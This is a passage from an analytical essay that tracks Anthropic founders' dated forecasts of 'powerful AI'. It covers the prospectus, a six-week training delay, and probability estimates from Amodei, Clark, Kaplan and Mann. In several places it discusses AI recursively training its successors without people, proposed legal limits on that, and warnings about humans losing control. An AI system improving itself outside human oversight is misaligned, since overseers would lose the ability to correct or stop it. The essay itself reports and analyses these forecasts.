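| October 2024 | 7 to 12 years | October 2031 to October 2036 |
| September 2026 | 5 to 10 years | September 2031 to September 2036 |

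The dates barely moved in 23 months, so the slide rate is about 0. The 2024 span included a wait of about two years for powerful AI. The 2026 span has no room for that wait, so if the medical progress still takes five to ten years, powerful AI would have to arrive at about the time he was writing.

He probably didn't mean that. "5–10 years" is the phrase people remember from the earlier essay, and he may have repeated it without its starting point, as he did in January with "1–5 years" for jobs. "Could" also allows for the medical progress to take longer.

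### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "everything is happening faster". His opening case for slowing down gives no date for powerful AI. He mentioned "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", but in context this describes who would be able to build it, not an existing system.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research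 into making AI more capable.

Starting six weeks later could make Anthropic's next model miss the web post's window. If pretraining, later training and safety tests take four months altogether, a model begun in early December would be ready in early April, before the window ends, but one begun in mid-January would not be ready until mid-May, after it ends.

The web post was about powerful AI in general, though, and Anthropic's delay doesn't bind other developers. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, published in December. Their median estimate was that the six-week delay to training would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible when rivals carry on and Anthropic's own researchers keep working on smaller models.

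The effect on the early-2027 date can be estimated with the model used earlier for Amodei's February odds, which assumes the same chance of arrival every year. The table gives the chance that powerful AI arrives by the end of April 2027, assuming it had not arrived by 5 December.

| Effect of the delay | Median of two years | Median of three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 8.8% |
| Two and a half days | 12.7% | 8.7% |
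| Six weeks | 9.4% | 6.4% |

The decimals are there only to show the differences. The model leaves out the summer's acceleration, so the true chances may be higher. But the AI Futures Project's estimate lowers them by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. If powerful AI arrives months after April 2027, Anthropic won't be able to blame this delay for it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that they opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

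Lawyers check a prospectus far more carefully than an essay. American investors can sue over an important false statement in a prospectus, and the legal protection that public companies usually have for their forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. A firm date for powerful AI in a prospectus would therefore have been a legal risk.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, lists ten main takeaways, none of which is a date for powerful AI. Such a date would have been hard to leave out, so the prospectus probably doesn't contain one.

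Anthropic warned investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until the acceleration has already occurred, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026). The company was admitting that even the people building the AI may be bad at predicting when it will improve. The warning fits Amodei's description, in September 2026, of an acceleration that had begun in the summer. Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

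On the website for the offering, Anthropic said that AI, "if managed well", "could rapidly accelerate scientific innovation" and bring cures for major diseases "within reach". It gave investors no deadline for these cures, while Amodei's September essay gave one of ten years at most.

In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic had made bolder claims in its private pitch deck than in public. The prospectus may omit a date more because of legal advice than a change of mind, so the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic had lost confidence in its forecast of early 2027.

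Anthropic's spending is somewhat better evidence of what it expected. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue at that level. Anthropic was clearly counting on enormous growth, but things other than powerful AI could produce that growth, and the company may be spreading the purchases over many years.

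According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centered on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company warned that it would lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later, Amodei proposed a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The two positions are compatible if AI does much of the work of building its successor but people remain in charge, and if the same limit applies to every company. But an investor who read only the prospectus might have expected powerful AI sooner than Amodei wanted the law to allow.

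### Arrived, on schedule or late?

Since September, Anthropic does not appear to have declared that powerful AI has arrived, is on schedule or is late. Amodei came closest to declaring its arrival when he said that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", but his definition of powerful AI requires much more than that.

In September and November he was also still trying to persuade governments to prepare for powerful AI. He had said in February that everyone in Washington would know when it arrived, and by that test it had not arrived.

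He didn't connect his talk of faster progress to the forecast date, though it could suggest that powerful AI was on schedule or even early. Anthropic's forecast stayed on its website through late November with no update, so a reader can't tell whether the company still believed it.

### When the forecaster can slow the work

Amodei's own company is building the powerful AI whose arrival he forecasts, and in 2026 he began trying to delay it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. If pacing works, powerful AI will by definition arrive later than it otherwise would.

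This makes a missed date harder to interpret. Suppose Vera, the forecaster from the earlier examples, now runs an AI company. She gives powerful AI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and a 30% chance if the whole industry does. She thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown. Her overall probability is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%

A skeptic gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, whether or not the industry slows down. If it doesn't arrive and nobody slowed down, the skeptic had given that outcome 80% and Vera 30%, so the evidence favours the skeptic by 2.7 to 1. If it doesn't arrive and the industry did slow down, Vera had given that outcome 70%, so the evidence favours the skeptic by only 1.1 to 1. A slowdown therefore makes a missed date much weaker evidence against Vera's forecast, and she can help cause a slowdown.

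A forecast of early arrival may also bring the arrival forward, because it attracts money and engineers and gives rivals a reason to hurry. The date therefore depends on what people choose to do. Amodei makes a related point about danger in Part 2, where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the size of the risk depends on people's choices.

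Forecasters can address this by giving probabilities in advance both with and without a deliberate slowdown, then having someone else estimate how large the slowdown was. Amodei has not given separate probabilities, although he had named a deliberate slowdown as the main obstacle to his August 2023 forecast. The AI Futures Project has estimated the slowdown from Anthropic's delay at two or three days, which is far too short to excuse missing the early-2027 forecast. But an industry-wide slowdown of a year or two would make it nearly impossible to judge a forecast for any date after the slowdown began.

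His January forecast about recursive self-improvement has the same problem, but more seriously, because in November he proposed a law to prevent what he had forecast. If Congress passes that law and the companies obey it, the law will have stopped his forecast from coming true.

### The charge of hype

Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's warnings had led people to accuse it of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Those who allege hype argue that when a company calls its own product dangerously powerful, it is also advertising it. Those who allege regulatory capture argue that strict rules would hurt smaller rivals more than a company that can easily afford auditors. Critics can also cite the timing, since he published the first essay about six weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares.

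Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" in its prospectus, mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal business. Legal caution can explain some of this, but a company that issued warnings mainly to create hype among investors would be unlikely to tone them down in a prospectus.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". He pointed to its decision to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for competitors to do so. In Part 2 he added that it had given up revenue or much of its lead many times for the sake of its mission. He has also said that he doesn't want the power that critics suspect him of seeking. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in a television interview in November 2025, Amodei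 argued for more regulation and for leaving fewer decisions about AI to the heads of big technology companies.

The training delay somewhat supports his side. In late October Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and would act alone only on the evaluators. A month later Anthropic postponed its next model without waiting for anyone else. But the postponement came eleven days after its shares began trading, and a company gives up little to show restraint when it holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

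## What the other co-founders said

Most of the dated claims so far came from Dario Amodei or from Anthropic as a company. Three of his co-founders, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, have also given dates. Daniela Amodei, another co-founder and Dario's sister, has questioned whether AGI is still a useful idea.

| Date of statement | Speaker | What would arrive | Hedge | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
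| March 2025 | Clark | Powerful AI | "We have this notion" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| July 2025 | Mann | Some kind of superintelligence | 50% | About 2028 |
| September 2025 | Clark | Powerful AI | "pretty well on track" | End of 2026, with many copies in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Kaplan | AI able to do most white-collar work | None | December 2027 to December 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kaplan | A decision on whether to let AI train itself | "could" | 2027 to 2030 |
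| May 2026 | Clark | AI that trains a better successor without people | About 30% | By the end of 2027 |
| May 2026 | Clark | The same | About 60% or more | By the end of 2028 |
| Reported October 2026 | Clark | The same | "could" | 2027 |
| October 2026 | Clark | The singularity | None | Already begun |

These claims are about different things, but three of the things can be put in order. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best people in practically every field, which is a higher bar than powerful AI. AI that can do AI research without people is probably a lower bar, since Greenblatt's first condition for powerful AI was that it could do this. So if someone's views are consistent, then for any given date

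chance of superintelligence ≤ chance of powerful AI ≤ chance of automated AI research

The second part is unlikely to fail. Amodei's definition allows powerful AI to be weak in a few fields, and AI research might be one of them, but the definition requires it to be strong in programming, mathematics and engineering.

### Clark and the company's date

Clark was the first co-founder to repeat the company's date of "late 2026 or early 2027", in the March 2025 answer to Politico that Willison quotes.

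In September 2025 he wrote that things were "pretty well on track" for the powerful AI described in Amodei's essay. He thought developers would be able to build the system at the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027, though he said there were many reasons this might not happen. Redwood Research took the post as confirmation that Anthropic still held roughly its early-2027 view.

Clark confirmed the date only loosely. He put the model and its many copies at different times. Amodei's full definition requires both, so on Clark's schedule powerful AI would meet it only in 2027, perhaps months after the web post's window closed. "On track" also describes progress so far more than the odds of meeting the date, so someone could say it and still think they will probably miss the date.

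One reader of Redwood Research's post said that Anthropic had by then gone a while without repeating the early-2027 claim in its posts, and that Clark's was the only recent mention the reader knew of.

Clark's agreement with Amodei shouldn't count as a second independent opinion. The two have worked closely since 2016, when both were at OpenAI. A Chinese profile of Clark, 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), retells a speech he gave in 2025 at The Curve, an AI conference. He recalled walking around the OpenAI office with Amodei and feeling like traders who could see the 2008 financial crisis coming. After they founded Anthropic, he often phoned Amodei late at night or early in the morning, worried that Amodei's forecasts had turned out right again. Amodei would reply that there wasn't much time left.

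Clark and Amodei also use similar methods. According to 凤凰网, when Clark was a reporter at Bloomberg he printed out piles of research papers and charted AI's progress in vision, speech and video games. He noticed that all three were improving along similar exponential curves. Amodei also arrived at his date of 2026 or 2027 by extending a curve, so if this way of forecasting is misleading, it has probably misled both men in the same direction.

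### Mann and Kaplan

Benjamin Mann was the first co-founder besides Dario Amodei to give a numerical probability. In July 2025 he said on Lenny's Podcast that there was a 50% chance of some kind of superintelligence by about 2028.

Mann was forecasting superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than powerful AI, so his forecast is not necessarily later than the company's. He should have given powerful AI at least a 50% chance by the same date, and more if he thought superintelligence would take a while to follow. His median for powerful AI could therefore have been early 2027, late 2027 or even 2028. By "some kind of" superintelligence he may also have meant a fairly modest one, which would bring his dates for powerful AI and superintelligence closer together.

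In a Guardian interview printed on 2 December 2025, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described a choice about whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He considered this a very large risk and compared it to "letting AI kind of go". People might face the choice at some point from 2027 to 2030, according to the newspaper's *ULTIMATE RISK AI PIONEER WARNS OF DANGER OF HUMANS LOSING CONTROL*.

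Kaplan's dates are for the decision whether to let AI train itself, which nobody has to make until AI can do so, or nearly can. So he evidently thought this ability could exist as early as 2027 and might not exist until 2030. The midpoint of his range is the start of 2029. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building the next generation by itself. That would put it in the first part of Kaplan's range.

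Kaplan's date is also hard to check, because people could decide not to let AI train itself. If governments banned it in 2028, his forecast of a decision would be correct, but people might never learn when AI could have done it. The debate has already begun, since Amodei's November 2026 proposal for legal limits on recursive self-improvement amounts to deciding against it, at least for now.

In the same interview, Kaplan said that AI would be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years, or between December 2027 and December 2028. This is his closest claim to a date for powerful AI, though it sets a lower bar, because very little white-collar work requires the ability of a Nobel Prize winner. His range still begins about eight months after the company's window for powerful AI ends.

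His view had changed a lot in two years. In December 2023 he had told senators only that AI might begin to have an impact like the industrial revolution's "perhaps in the coming decade".

### Daniela Amodei's doubts about AGI

Daniela Amodei did not offer a date. In January 2026 she told CNBC that AGI had been a useful concept years ago for asking when AI would be as capable as a person, but that it might now be outdated. She said AI had already passed that point by some definitions, since Claude could write code about as well as many professional engineers, but that people could still do a lot that Claude couldn't.

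A month later her brother told Patel that he didn't believe "we're basically at AGI". The two remarks are compatible, because she was talking about some definitions of AGI and he had a demanding one in mind. He replaced the term with his own definition and predicted when AI would meet it. She only pointed out that a single threshold doesn't fit a technology that is far ahead of people in some skills and behind them in others.

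Her objection also partly applies to his replacement term, "powerful AI". "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" is still a single threshold, and an AI could prove famous theorems for a year or more before it wrote an extremely good novel. In that period, people who agreed about everything AI could do would still disagree about whether powerful AI had arrived.

### AI research without people

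Clark made his most precise forecast in early May 2026, in an essay in his newsletter, Import AI. He forecast a system that could train a more powerful successor by itself, "no-human-involved". He put the chance at 30% by the end of 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought somebody might demonstrate it within one to two years with a model that wasn't among the most advanced.

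He told Axios the same week that it was "more likely than not" by the end of 2028 and that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further". Most of the founders' dated claims are less complete than this.

His case rested mainly on benchmarks. The Decoder's example is SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, on which scores had risen from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Those scores are good evidence about writing software to a specification, but weaker evidence about choosing which experiments to run, a part of AI research where models were still clearly worse than people.

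If Clark spread the extra 30 percentage points evenly over 2028, his median date was around the start of September 2028. His 30% figure for the end of 2027 matters more for the company's forecast. Powerful AI should be at least as hard as automated AI research, so Clark can't consistently have given it more than about a 30% chance by then. If the chance of arrival is the same in each of the 20 months to December 2027, the limit for the first 12 months, to the end of April 2027, is about 19%. Since Clark expected progress to speed up, his real figure for those 12 months was probably lower.

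Eight months earlier he had said the company's date was pretty well on track. Either he had since become less confident, or by "on track" he had never meant that powerful AI would probably arrive by that date.

Later that month he gave a lecture at the University of Oxford, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, published an essay based on it. He made several shorter-term forecasts there, which TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) lists:

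- People and AI working together will make a breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize within a year, by May 2027.
- Companies led by AI will bring in millions in revenue within 18 months, by November 2027.
- Two-legged robots will help people at work within two years, by May 2028.
- AI could be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028.

The first forecast, a breakthrough by people working with AI, requires much less of the AI than Anthropic's claim about AI that matches Nobel Prize winners. The AI might contribute one crucial idea and be useless for the rest of the project. If Clark had still expected millions of Nobel-level AIs by early 2027, a single joint breakthrough by May would have been a very cautious prediction. The list is therefore more consistent with his 30% than with the company's date.

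Read loosely, the first forecast has probably already come true. In October, Clark cited AI's part in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so a stricter reading would require a result in physics, chemistry or medicine, and the forecast runs until May.

Anthropic didn't adopt Clark's probabilities. He co-wrote its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*, which includes a timeline of how the company's work has changed. The timeline gives no year for the stage at which AI builds and trains the next AI, labelling it "20XX?". Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The paper and Clark's own newsletter, in which he gave a 60% chance by a stated year, were published within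 about a month of each other.

### A year earlier?

In mid-October 2026, the Indian newspaper Patrika reported in *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026) that Clark had moved his estimate from 2028 to 2027 for when AI will be able to turn itself into better AI without human help. If that is accurate, his date moved a year earlier in about five months, a slide rate of roughly −2.4.

The report gives no probability and doesn't quote Clark, so it is hard to tell how much he had changed his mind. He had already given 2027 a 30% chance in May, and "could become a reality by 2027" would fit that estimate. But Patrika contrasts the new date with the old one, which suggests that he moved the date he considered "more likely than not" from 2028 to 2027.

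If he moved the whole 60% to the end of 2027, his probability for that date rose from 30% to 60%. Justifying that change would take evidence 3.5 times as likely if automated research is coming by then as if it isn't. The acceleration that Amodei described in September might be enough. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast came from the same month as Patrika's report.

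Even this wouldn't bring Clark's forecast back to the company's date. If the chance is 60% by the end of 2027, it is between a quarter and a third by the end of April, depending on whether he spread the probability evenly over the months or assumed that each month has the same chance of success if all earlier ones failed. Powerful AI would be less likely than that, since it also has to be very good at biology and writing novels.

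### "The singularity is here"

On 17 October 2026, Clark told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok that "the singularity is here," according to the text of his lecture in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). This is the boldest claim any Anthropic founder has made about the present.

Clark defined the singularity less dramatically than the word suggests, as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun, though in the newsletter's introduction he wrote more cautiously of "the early stages". He also quoted the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described progress driven by "greater-than-human intelligence", a stricter test than Clark's.

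He said AI was "contributing to its own development" and that the general speed-up of science would come "in the coming years". He did not say that powerful AI had arrived or that AI was building itself. 凤凰网 reports that he imagined one human scientist leading hundreds or thousands of AI scientists, with perhaps a billion virtual researchers in a world that now has about ten million human ones. He did give a year for the economic effects, citing an internal projection in which American output could approach $44 trillion by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026).

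Some of Clark's evidence matched parts of Amodei's definition. He said AI was already more capable than the vast majority of the world's software engineers. In November, he described in *Import AI 480* a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model that had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing open since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Amodei's definition includes both proving unsolved theorems and working alone for days. But it covers most fields, and mathematics is the field where a computer can most easily check the answer.

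### Whether they shared one forecast

The founders' statements agree much better about the end of 2028 than about early 2027.

| Speaker | What would arrive | Chance by about the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in many fields | 70–80% (by March 2029) |
| Mann, July 2025 | Some kind of superintelligence | 50% |
| Kaplan, December 2025 | AI able to do most white-collar work | High, judging by his wording |
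| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | A country of geniuses | 49–63% |
| Clark, May 2026 | Automated AI research | 60% or a little more |

The range for Amodei's February odds assumes the same chance of arrival every year, with a median of either two or three years. If all these people shared one forecast, the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2028 would have to be at least Mann's 50% for superintelligence and at most Clark's roughly 60% for automated research. Amodei's odds fall in almost exactly that range.

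The statements agree partly by luck. They were made up to 14 months apart, Mann's "about 2028" is vague, and people who work together tend to settle on similar numbers. Still, the founders in the table seem to have shared a rough view that AI had perhaps even odds, or slightly better, of reaching or passing the level of the best experts around 2028.

The other co-founders did not all agree with the date on the company's website. In a footnote to his November 2025 analysis for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that he knew of nobody at Anthropic apart from Clark and Dario Amodei who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many people there expected it only somewhat later. Kaplan's interview a month later fits that description well. Mann's forecast of a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2028 doesn't contradict it, because his median for powerful AI could still be well after April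 2027.

By the middle of 2026, the remark overstated support for the early date, because neither of the two exceptions, Amodei and Clark, clearly held it any longer. Amodei's odds in February implied a chance of between a quarter and a third that powerful AI would arrive by the end of April 2027, and Clark's in May implied less than a fifth. The faster progress of the summer may have moved one or both of them back toward the early date, but Amodei has published no new odds, and Clark's reported move to 2027 was about automated research.
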